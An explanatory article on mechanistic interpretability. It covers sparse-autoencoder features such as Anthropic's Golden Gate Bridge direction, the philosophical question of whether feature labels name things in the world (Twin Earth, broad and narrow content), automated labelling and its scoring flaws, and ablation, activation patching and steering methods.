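# Internal interventions and world-level feature labels in mechanistic interpretability

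## The question and the ideas it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers look inside a network for parts that do a recognisable job, describe the job in a few words, and test the description by altering the part and watching how the output changes. Much of their vocabulary comes from the study of minds. They say, for example, that a part "represents" a city or "detects" a curve, and these words raise the old philosophical question of how far the meaning of an inner state depends on what lies outside the thing that has it.

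A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers, each made up of many units called neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from earlier in the network, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. A language model is a network that takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. At any point in the calculation, the model has a long list of activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry. A direction in that space is a pattern of fixed proportions across the whole list.

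Directions matter because single neurons in large models are hard to describe. One neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more meaningful directions than they have dimensions, by making those directions nearly perpendicular to one another. If so, the parts worth naming are spread over many neurons, and researchers have to search for them.

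### The Golden Gate Bridge direction

In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the best-known attempt to do this. Its subject was Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that the company had released that March and has long since replaced. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, recorded activations from halfway through the model and trained a second, auxiliary network to re-describe them. This auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, approximates each list of activations x as a sum of directions:

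x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and b is a constant. Each f(x) is a non-negative number that gives the amount of the corresponding direction in x. Training reduces both the error of the approximation and a penalty that grows with the total of the amounts. The penalty discourages using many directions at once, so nearly all the amounts are zero for any given token, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". In the largest autoencoder, n was about 34 million, but on average fewer than 300 directions were active on a token.

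The re-description is lossy and may leave up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Roughly 65% of the 34 million directions were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The directions also depend partly on the autoencoder's size and training, as well as on Claude 3 Sonnet.

One of them, number 31,164,353, became famous. The team ranked the texts in their dataset by how strongly each activated the direction. Nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and weaker ones were on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. The direction was also active on relevant images, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. It had the highest average activation of any direction on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in each of six other languages (Chinese, Japanese,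 Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek). The team labeled it "Golden Gate Bridge".

The researchers then steered with the direction, meaning they forced it to a chosen value while the model was producing text. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reported in a summary for general readers that the model did this when asked "what is your physical form?", to which the unaltered model usually replied that it had none. The company briefly let the public talk to a version with the direction turned up. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, described the direction as a combination of neurons that becomes active at a mention or a picture of the bridge.

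The experiment was a good test because the label could have failed to predict the effect of steering. Templeton and colleagues chose the label by looking only at inputs on which the direction was active, then steered on inputs where it was inactive. The direction might have responded to the bridge but had no particular effect on the output, or an effect on punctuation. Instead, the label gave a fair idea of what the intervention would do on these other inputs, and the team called this compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses its directions.

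*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes that appeared soon after the paper, objected that naming a direction from its highest activations gives a false sense of security, because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the direction is active. Templeton and colleagues had already reported that the label fits the text less well as activation weakens. They listed several possible reasons, including that the label slightly misdescribes what the direction does.

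Even if the fit were perfect, another difficulty would remain. The label names the bridge, but steering changed numbers inside a computer, not the bridge, and the model had no contact with the bridge during the test. Earlier work by the same group had concentrated on directions with labels such as "Arabic script", which anyone can check against the tokens. Arabic script is proximal, meaning that it is present in the system's input, whereas a bridge is distal, meaning that it is out in the world and the model receives only words and pixels related to it.

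### Vehicle and content

Such a label connects what philosophers of mind call a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicles and the territory is the content. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the vehicle would be activity along direction 31,164,353, and the content, if the label is right, would be the Golden Gate Bridge.

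Interpretability researchers have tended to use the word "feature" both for a neuron or direction inside a network and for a property of an input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, where the Golden Gate Bridge is one of their examples. The philosopher Iwan Williams had already collected examples in a post called *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In an influential 2020 paper on image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside a network. In the same paper they described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the word refers to parts of dogs.

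Sliding between vehicle and content does little harm in conversation but some harm in research, because the two call for different evidence. Researchers can find a vehicle by measuring and altering the network, but its content is harder to establish. Williams and colleagues adopt a definition of a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something external and so to drive appropriate behaviour. This definition explains why the bridge study needed both activating examples and steering. The activating examples, meaning the inputs that most strongly activated the direction, gave evidence that it carried information, and steering gave evidence that it affected behaviour. They show that the direction is active on text about the bridge and can produce such text, but neither obviously shows that the direction is about that bridge.

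Williams and colleagues ask this question in its general form: what makes an internal state represent cats, and not dogs or things shaped like cats? Their candidates include the state's relations to inputs from the environment, to the system's behaviour, to the examples in its training data, and to other internal states. Unlike relations among internal states, a relation to the environment extends outside the network. A philosophical thought experiment from the 1970s shows what follows if what a state represents depends on such a relation.

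### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours. People there speak English, but the liquid they call "water" is not H₂O. It has a long, complicated formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell XYZ from water. It quenches thirst, falls as rain and fills the lakes.

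Putnam set his example in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth, and his exact duplicate in appearance, feelings and inner monologue lives on Twin Earth. Both say "water". Putnam argued that Oscar's word applied to H₂O in 1750, just as it does today, and that his twin's word applied to XYZ. He concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", because the two men talk about different substances even though examining them would reveal no other difference.

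Putnam's argument is only as strong as his account of how speakers use words like "water." When a person points at a glass and calls the liquid in it water, she means whatever is the same liquid as that, and it may take a lot of science to discover what counts as the same. On this account, a speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken. This is Putnam's answer to the objection that in 1750 the word applied to any clear, drinkable liquid and that chemists later narrowed it.

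The example has a well-known flaw. Human bodies are mostly water, so a man on a planet without any could not be Oscar's exact duplicate. Putnam's other cases avoid this problem. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that he had the same idea of both trees. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms, because some people in his community could tell the difference.

Putnam was writing about words, but other philosophers, above all Tyler Burge, extended the argument to thoughts. In Burge's most famous example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* retells, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, since arthritis affects only joints. If the same man, unchanged inside, lived in a community whose doctors used "arthritis" for rheumatic complaints in general, the belief he expressed in the same words would have a different content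 and might well be true. The outside factor here is the way other people talk, rather than a liquid as in Oscar's case. Both arguments depend on thinkers not knowing everything about what they are thinking of, so that the content of their thoughts can depend partly on the world or on experts.

These cases led to a distinction between narrow and broad content. A system's internal states fix its narrow content on their own, so exact internal duplicates always share it. Broad content depends partly on the system's surroundings or history, so exact internal duplicates can differ in it. If Putnam and Burge are right, beliefs about water and arthritis have broad content.

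Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Some hold that nearly all content is broad and see little use for any other kind. Gabriel Segal and a few others hold that the examples fail. Segal points to ideas such as phlogiston, which refer to nothing real. People still reasoned with the idea of phlogiston and acted on it, so the environment cannot have supplied its content, and perhaps the environment does not supply the content of "water" either. Others take a middle position and think that a single belief can have both a broad content and a narrow one. The Stanford entry calls the existence of narrow content controversial.

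A neural network is in some ways a better subject for the test than Oscar, because his body contains water and so can't be exactly duplicated on Twin Earth, while a network contains none. Suppose that Twin Earth has its own Golden Gate Bridge, a different structure from ours but with the same look, name and write-ups. A company there trains a model on text that matches ours token for token, using the same random starting numbers and the same procedure, so the two models end up with identical weights. In both models, the same direction responds to the same strings, and forcing it to ten times its maximum produces the same words. The researchers on Twin Earth would give it the same label but mean their own bridge by it. A bridge is a particular object rather than a kind of stuff, but the case is otherwise like Putnam's, because the labels name different things even though every measurement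 of the network agrees across the two planets.

This does not prove that the direction itself has broad content. Perhaps only the label does, because the people who wrote it have their own connections to bridges.

### Individualism and anti-individualism

Whether content is broad is a separate question from whether explanations of behaviour should use broad content to classify internal states. Philosophers debate the second question as individualism versus anti-individualism. Individualists hold that these explanations should classify a system's states only by their internal properties, while anti-individualists hold that they may, or must, classify them partly by their relations to the environment. An individualist would put Oscar's thought and his twin's in the same class for scientific purposes, and would treat the two Claude directions the same way. An anti-individualist can accept that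 the vehicles are the same and still put the states in different classes, because they represent different things.

Burge coined the word "individualism" in 1979 for a position he opposed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, by the early 21st century few philosophers denied his own thesis, which concerns the nature of mental states. That agreement does not settle whether psychology is individualistic. In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, Egan (1991) accepted that a view like Putnam's had become standard for the meanings of words and still argued that psychology, though not required to be individualistic, would most likely turn out to be.

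Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that a scientific psychology must class the states of Oscar and his twin together. He held that a science sorts things by their causal powers, meaning what they can bring about across possible circumstances, and that these powers depend on a thing's internal make-up. Oscar and his twin have the same make-up, so their states can cause the same things. Fodor compared classing their states separately to sorting every particle in the universe by whether a certain dime of his lay heads up. Egan replied that reputable sciences often use relational kinds, as when geologists separate igneous from sedimentary rock by its origin, whatever its microstructure.

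Egan also argued that an explanation can use words with broad meanings and still sort states individualistically, which bears directly on labels. She took an example from the philosopher Brian Loar. Someone finds a diary and does not know whether the diarist lived on Earth or on Twin Earth. One entry reads, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." The diarist stayed out because she believed that the water was rough and that one should not swim in rough water. This explanation seems complete even though the reader does not know which liquid she had in mind. It uses the word "water" but does not depend on the liquid's chemistry. An investigator who insisted on one explanation for H₂O and another for XYZ would lose a generalisation that covers both.

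So we cannot tell what kind of explanation we have from its vocabulary. Burge drew the opposite conclusion from David Marr's scientific theory of vision, and Egan disputed his reading of it. The diary example shows only that a word with a broad meaning can be a convenient way to refer to a state, so it does not refute Burge. We still have to examine the role the word plays in the rest of the explanation.

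### What the bridge case leaves open

The explanation "The model called itself the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had turned up the Golden Gate Bridge direction" combines a causal claim with a description of the direction. The causal claim is about numbers in a network and would be equally true on Twin Earth. The description names an object that the network has been exposed to only through text and images.

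The name may only help people remember which direction it refers to, in which case "direction 31,164,353" would explain the same behaviour equally well. But an explanation of why the unaltered model correctly tells someone how to get to the bridge may have to mention how the model's states came to be connected with the real bridge, because correctness is a relation between the answer and that place. The same study can also sort states by their internal properties when describing a mechanism and by their relations to the world when describing a success, without contradiction.

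Published interpretability work seldom makes the choice explicit. Williams and colleagues think philosophy could help with the question of what fixes content, and they describe engagement with philosophy among interpretability researchers as a minority trend. Researchers can still take a position without stating it, through the evidence they accept for a label and the results that would lead them to withdraw it. The question is what kind of explanation results when the interventions change only the inside of a network but the labels mention the world outside it, and whether the people who give that explanation notice what kind it is.

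## Choosing a component and labelling it

Researchers must first choose which parts of a network to label. The bridge study labelled directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned. Other researchers choose single neurons or larger pieces of a network, and the field calls all of these "features". Some definitions of "feature" describe only the inside of the network, while others also mention a concept outside it. Researchers who adopt a definition of the second kind have already combined an internal description with an external one before they label anything.

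### What counts as a "feature"

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space, such as a direction, whose activation predicts the presence or expression of a concept and is causally relevant to that concept. The bridge direction seems to meet both conditions, given its activating examples and the effect of steering with it.

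The survey defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that stays the same across contexts, such as "a dog", "the colour red" or "words of praise". This definition doesn't distinguish a dog, which is an animal, from words of praise, which are text, even though a language model can receive only the text. It also allows for concepts that humans have no name for, although the survey mostly uses "feature" for representations of concepts that humans can interpret.

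Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a much less demanding definition of a feature. They call it "simply a subspace", meaning all the points one can reach by combining a chosen set of directions. Showing that the subspace means anything requires separate evidence. In an appendix, they write that interpretability researchers also use the word for a neuron, a direction along which activations vary systematically with some property of interest, a direction in a sparse autoencoder's learned set, or a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour). They note that all of these are internal units on which a researcher can intervene.

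By contrast, Williams and colleagues offer a first-pass definition in which features involve a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition that the model uses to carry out a task.

| What a "feature" is | Requirement inside the network | Requirement outside it |
|---|---|---|
| A subspace, a neuron or an autoencoder direction | Researchers can measure and alter it | None |
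| A node in a circuit | It helps to produce some behaviour | None |
| A direction that varies with a property | Its activity varies systematically | A property that the activity varies with |
| A structure predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it | It affects what the model does | A concept that its activity predicts |
| A correspondence with an external condition | The model uses it in a task | The condition itself |

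Iwan Williams's complaint that "feature" sometimes means the vehicle and sometimes the content applies beyond the paper by Chris Olah and colleagues. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* also quotes a 2022 paper in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly use "feature" for what a neuron detects, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but sometimes for directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using "feature" for the vehicle and "concept" for the content. But a direction still counts as a feature in their sense only if it has the right relations to a concept, just as a dent in the ground counts as a footprint only if a foot made it.

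So the combination of an internal role with an outside concept is sometimes explicit. Anyone who adopts the survey's definition states it, and leaves open only whether the concept is a thing in the world or a kind of text. The subspace definition involves nothing outside the network until somebody writes a label. The two identical models on Earth and Twin Earth contain the same subspace, so they share the "feature" by that definition. By the survey's definition, they share it only if our bridge and its twin count as one concept, which the definition does not settle.

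None of this determines which components a researcher should pick. Different autoencoder settings produce finer or coarser sets of directions, sometimes with nothing to favour one set over another. This troubles many interpretability researchers, who write as though a network had one correct division into parts. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which is the real level. On their view, the best division depends on what the researcher wants to do, such as control outputs or detect deception. If they are right, the choice of component depends on the researcher's purposes, even though the component lies wholly inside the network.

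### From activations to a label

A person can read the activating examples for a handful of components and write the labels by hand, but nobody has time to do this for hundreds of thousands. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used another language model to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. Barez and colleagues call this kind of procedure "classical", and later versions still follow its outline.

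In their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe how researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to label neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded its neurons' activations. For each neuron, they kept the 20 excerpts on which it was most active. They then gave GPT-4 the tokens of these excerpts, with the neuron's activation on each token, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, which they used as the label.

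To score the label, they gave it to GPT-4 again, this time as a "simulator". The simulator saw the label and some text but not the neuron's real activations, and it had to predict the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between prediction and fact. If aₜ is the real activation at token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

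A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and a score near 0 means the label did not help predict them. The absolute size of the predictions doesn't matter, since doubling every sₜ leaves r unchanged.

Bills and colleagues also had to choose which text to use for scoring. A typical neuron is active so rarely that a random sample of text may contain almost no examples of it activating. They therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which used a mix of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron.

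OpenAI reported, in its announcement of the same title, that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than humans. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also cautioned that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation between text and activation, so it might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, and it leaves out what the neuron does to the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and its label would mention full stops in both cases.

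Researchers have since moved from neurons to the directions of sparse autoencoders and have found cheaper ways to score labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, that many others now use or adapt. They recorded activations over ten million tokens of web text, then asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to label each direction from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. One direction was active in phrases about returning to a place, circling back and having to retreat. Its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". A million labels made this way cost about $200.

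The research group EleutherAI has published a labelling prompt that has the model list up to five interesting tokens, write down what the excerpts have in common, list the tokens that the component makes more likely to come next, and only then write an explanation. Most of the prompt concerns the input, but the list of likely next tokens adds a little evidence about the output.

Paulo and colleagues argued that simulation tests the wrong thing. An autoencoder direction is active in fewer than one in ten thousand contexts, so predicting when it is active matters more than predicting how strongly. For their "detection" score, they show a scoring model the label and an excerpt and ask whether the component is active anywhere in the excerpt. For their "fuzzing" score, they mark some of the excerpt's tokens and ask whether the component is active on those tokens. A label that picks out the right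 tokens but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so using both scores is more informative than using one.

Pipelines from late 2026 are variations on this design. *DECODE* (2026) uses 20 activating examples for each component of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and generates three labels for each component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one set of articles to write labels and another to test them, with two language models that each write labels and test the other's. Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled components, still uses the original method, running OpenAI's 2023 prompts with newer models. Its *oai_token-act-pair* page shows some of the resulting labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also still uses simulation scores, to decide which components are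 interpretable enough for its detector.

### What else the label depends on

The network and the autoencoder determine how active a component is on any given text, but not which texts the labeller sees or what words it has for describing them.

The corpus comes first, because a component that is never active on it cannot be labelled. In the ten-million-token sample that Paulo and colleagues used, about 15% of the directions in a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B were never active. When they switched to a corpus closer to the model's training data, the figure for the same autoencoder fell to 1%. A different corpus can also produce a different label for the same component. Letting the labeller make its own test inputs can reduce this dependence on the corpus. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a system that labels parts of image models by generating and editing images, looking at the resulting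 activations and then proposing new experiments.

The sampling rule determines which activating examples the labeller sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples alone were often concise and specific but failed to describe the weaker ones. When they sampled evenly across the whole range of activation, the label could become too broad to be useful. The bridge direction also activates more weakly on other landmarks, so a labeller given an even sample might well have called it "famous landmarks". Recent pipelines use different sampling rules. *DECODE* takes five examples from each of four bands of activation strength, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes five from each band plus up to ten of the strongest examples.

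Even with a fixed rule, chance decides which examples the labeller gets. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied one step of the pipeline at a time on two language models. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between components, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). When they redrew the activating examples from the same corpus, this share was around zero for simulation scores on both models, and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection scores. For three of the four kinds of score they tried, the ten best-scoring components in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Rewording the label mattered far less, at least for simulation and detection scores.

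The scores changed while the labels stayed similar in wording, so their result is mainly a warning to anyone who uses a score to pick out the well-understood components. It does not show that the labels themselves are arbitrary.

Vocabulary is harder to measure. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron might represent a single concept that humans don't understand or have words for. The labeller will still write something, and ideally a low score will expose the poor fit. English also influences whether a label sounds distal, because it has many short names for bridges, cities and companies and few for statistical patterns in text. One label on Neuronpedia reads "the beginning of a new text or document", which describes the input. Another, written by GPT-4 Turbo, reads "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses". Without "terms and contexts related to",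 that label would have been about businesses rather than text, and it would presumably have scored much the same.

A single labelling model can also introduce the same biases into every label it writes. Barez and colleagues list this among the risks of automation, since a mistake that one person might make about a few components can affect all of them. They suggest that human experts check a random sample of the labels, for instance 5%.

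Sometimes the labeller influences which components researchers study. Bills and colleagues started with a random direction in activation space, labelled it, adjusted the direction to raise the label's score, and repeated the process. In one layer, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The text detector's cut-off has a similar effect, because it discards components whose labels score badly. In both cases, researchers chose the components because a language model could describe them in English, although the components are still parts of the network and their effects on the output don't depend on anyone's language.

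### Scores that miss mistakes

A good score should depend on the content of the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested whether a good score was possible without the label. In the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia has stored for GPT-2 small, excerpts on which the component is inactive carry 3.6 marks on average, and activating excerpts carry 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that only counts marks, and supplied it with the number that inactive excerpts have. The rule was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of excerpt, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the labels.

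The labels still contain information. On excerpts cut at random places, a scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right label and at 0.013 when it had another component's label. Chen found no clear sign that the language models had used the shortcut, and did not show that published rankings of components are wrong. But a high score on the stored tests is poor evidence of how much information a label contains.

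In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had already checked the highest-scoring original GPT-2 XL labels directly. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6% of the model's neurons) and checked whether each neuron was active on everything its label covers and on nothing else.

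The researchers built two sets of sentences for every label. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence, to test whether the neuron was active on it. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covers them. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and left out the wrong and ambiguous ones.

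On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the strings its label covered (precision), and the label covered 50% of the strings that activated the neuron (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

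The labels still did much better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with zero for labels paired with neurons at random. Among the 300 neurons, however, labels that GPT-4 scored higher did not do better in the audit (the correlation was −0.1). This may be partly because all 300 had GPT-4 scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect. The labels did even worse when Huang and colleagues tested them by intervening on the neurons.

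These numbers apply to the neurons of an old model, and nobody should read them as error rates for today's autoencoder labels. The reason that the original scores missed so many errors is more general, and Huang and colleagues explain it with an invented case. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000", and that its label is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, so on a list that gives the two years equal space its precision is 0.5. GPT-4 scores the label on ten excerpts. Five are the neuron's top activating examples, which contain "2000", and the other five come at random from the corpus. The mistake can only lower the score if one of the random excerpts happens to contain "2001", because only then will the simulator predict activity that does not occur. If a share p of the corpus's excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

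1 − (1 − p)⁵

Suppose p is 0.001, meaning that one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001. The chance that five random excerpts catch the mistake is then 1 − 0.999⁵, which is about 0.005, or one in 200. Otherwise, the half-wrong label gets a perfect score, provided the simulator applies it correctly to everything else. It would take about 693 random excerpts to have an even chance of including at least one "2001".

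As a remedy, Huang and colleagues recommend taking test strings from the label itself. For "year 2000 and 2001", half of the strings will then contain "2001", which exposes the mistake immediately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* makes the test harder in another way, by including excerpts on which the component is inactive but a similar one is active. These excerpts are more likely to resemble what the label describes.

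The same arithmetic applies to labels that name things in the world. "Golden Gate Bridge" and "text containing the words Golden Gate Bridge" give different predictions only for excerpts such as a description of the bridge that never names it. Such excerpts are rare in most corpora, so p is small and a random sample will seldom separate the two labels. For labels that name our bridge and its twin on Twin Earth, p is zero because the text on the two planets is the same.

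### Labels as sets of strings

Huang and colleagues had to decide what a label means before they could count a neuron not activating on "Thursday" as an error. They observe that "years between 2000 and 2003" would ordinarily refer to certain years, which are abstract entities. But a language model processes only strings, so they treat the meaning of a label as a set of strings. For this label, the set contains "2000" and "2001" but also "the year before 2002". There are infinitely many ways to refer to a year, so an experimenter has to use a short list of strings from the set.

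This gives the label a precise claim to make about the neuron. Write S(E) for the set of strings that belongs to a label E, and a(q) for the neuron's activation on a string q. The label is correct if, for every q in a chosen test set,

a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in S(E)

The test set also has to include strings outside S(E), such as "pizza", so that the experimenter can notice activity the label does not predict.

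Testing with a list of strings makes sense because GPT-2 XL takes strings as input, and nobody can feed it a year or a bridge. Once the researchers have written out their list, the claim is also about the network alone. The network's weights determine whether the neuron is active on "2001", so two identical networks will respond the same way to every string on the list, even if they are on different planets.

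Writing out the list takes knowledge that isn't in the neuron. "The year before 2002" belongs on the list because it refers to 2001, and only someone who knows English and a little arithmetic can tell. "The bridge from San Francisco to Marin County" belongs on the list for "Golden Gate Bridge" because of where the bridge is. In the audit, GPT-3.5 supplied most of this knowledge and the researchers checked its work. The claim about the component is now only about strings, but people use their knowledge of the bridge to work out which strings it covers. Researchers on Twin Earth would arrive at the same list by thinking about a different bridge.

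Many labels don't pick out a definite set. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes the question mark. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. In conversation, a listener can ask what the speaker meant, but someone reading a stored label can't. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

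*Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes a small structured language for labels. The labeller has to specify whether a label refers to an exact token (a "symbol"), the forms of a word (a "lexeme") or a category of meaning (a "field"). A reader can work out which strings a symbol or lexeme covers without knowing anything about the world, but applying a field requires knowing which words refer to members of the category.

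Treating labels as sets of strings is a choice that goes unstated in most pipelines. A scoring model receives the label "Golden Gate Bridge" and an excerpt, and judges whether the component is active. Its answers will be nearly the same whether the label names a bridge or a set of texts about one, so the people who run the pipeline never have to decide which is meant. Paulo and colleagues come close to deciding when they say that a label should serve as a classifier that separates activating contexts from the rest. Such a classifier needs only a set of strings, or a set of strings and images for the bridge direction. But someone who reads "Golden Gate Bridge" in a list of labels will probably take it to name the bridge, and whether that is the right content for the label is a separate question.

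Joshi and colleagues describe the same gap in terms of evidence. A good score supports the claim that the label predicts when the component will be active on new text, which is weaker than the conclusion researchers would like to draw, that the component corresponds to the concept its label names. The score also does not confirm that the component has any part in producing the model's output. Researchers have to alter the component to find that out.

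## Intervening on internal states

To find out what a component does, researchers overwrite its value while the network is running, let the computation finish, and compare the output with what the network would have produced otherwise.

Let M(b) be the network's output on a base input b, and let M[c ← v](b) be its output on b when component c is set to the value v and the rest of the computation runs as usual. A language model computes each component at every token, so the researcher must also choose the token at which to intervene. As before, a(x) is the component's activation on an input x without intervention. The main procedures differ in how they choose v.

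| Procedure | Value v that the component receives |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average of a(x) over a dataset |
| Activation patching | a(s), the component's value on a source input s |
| Steering | A value that the researcher chooses |

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest way is to set the component's activation to zero. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to replace the activation with its average, because zero has no special meaning.

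Both versions of ablation are imprecise. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations encode that the text is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. Ablating a component can spoil the answer by disturbing any of this information. It can also make an important component look unimportant, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation made up for about 70% of the missing effect.

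### Activation patching

Patching lets the researcher choose which piece of information to change. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with the base input "The year after 2023 is" and the source input "The year after 2000 is". The model should answer "2024" to the first and "2001" to the second. Now suppose that it processes the base input while one component takes its value from the source. If that component carries the year and the model uses it for this task, then

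M[c ← a(s)](b) = M(s) = "2001"

If the model still answers "2024", the result counts against the label "years". The two inputs differ only in the year, so a change in the answer can't be due to the grammar or the subject.

Real results usually fall in between, so researchers need a scale. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a standard procedure with three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a "clean" prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores its activations. The researcher then runs it on a "corrupted" prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and finally repeats the corrupted run with one component restored to its value from the clean run. The corrupted prompt is therefore the base input, and the clean prompt is the source.

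In each run, the researcher subtracts the model's score for "Rome" from its score for "Paris". These scores, called logits, are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Suppose that the difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The normalised effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75

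Restoring this one component moved the score three quarters of the way from the corrupted result to the clean one. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same formula to study how language models count the letters in a word. Its corrupted prompts change the word, the letter or both.

Two components can each have an effect of 0.75 if one feeds into the other, so 0.75 is not a component's share of the total effect. Barez and colleagues warn that the effect can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it can become very large when the clean and corrupted scores are close together. The effect also depends on what the researcher measures. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the three logit differences above would give "Paris" probabilities of about 0.98, 0.12 and 0.92. With these probabilities, the same formula gives 0.93 instead of 0.75.

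Results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. An earlier team added random noise to the tokens that name the subject and found that neuron layers around the sixteenth in GPT-2 XL stood out in recalling facts. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with a similar one, those layers no longer stood out. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement because noise may push the network into states it never reaches on real text.

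Patching can also run in the opposite direction, from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Restoring a clean value tests whether a component is enough to recover the answer, and inserting a corrupted value tests whether the answer depends on that component. If the answer requires two components together, corrupting either one makes the answer wrong, but restoring only one doesn't recover it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't change it. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

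### Steering

For steering, the researcher chooses the value outright, as Anthropic's team did with the Golden Gate Bridge direction. It is also common to add some amount of a direction to whatever is already there. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, write this as

h′ = h + α|h|d

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and token, |h| is its length as a vector, d is a direction of length 1, and α sets the size of the push as a fraction of |h|. They also define a swap, which replaces an old direction d₁ with a new one d₂:

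h′ = h − (h·d₁)d₁ + k|h·d₁|d₂

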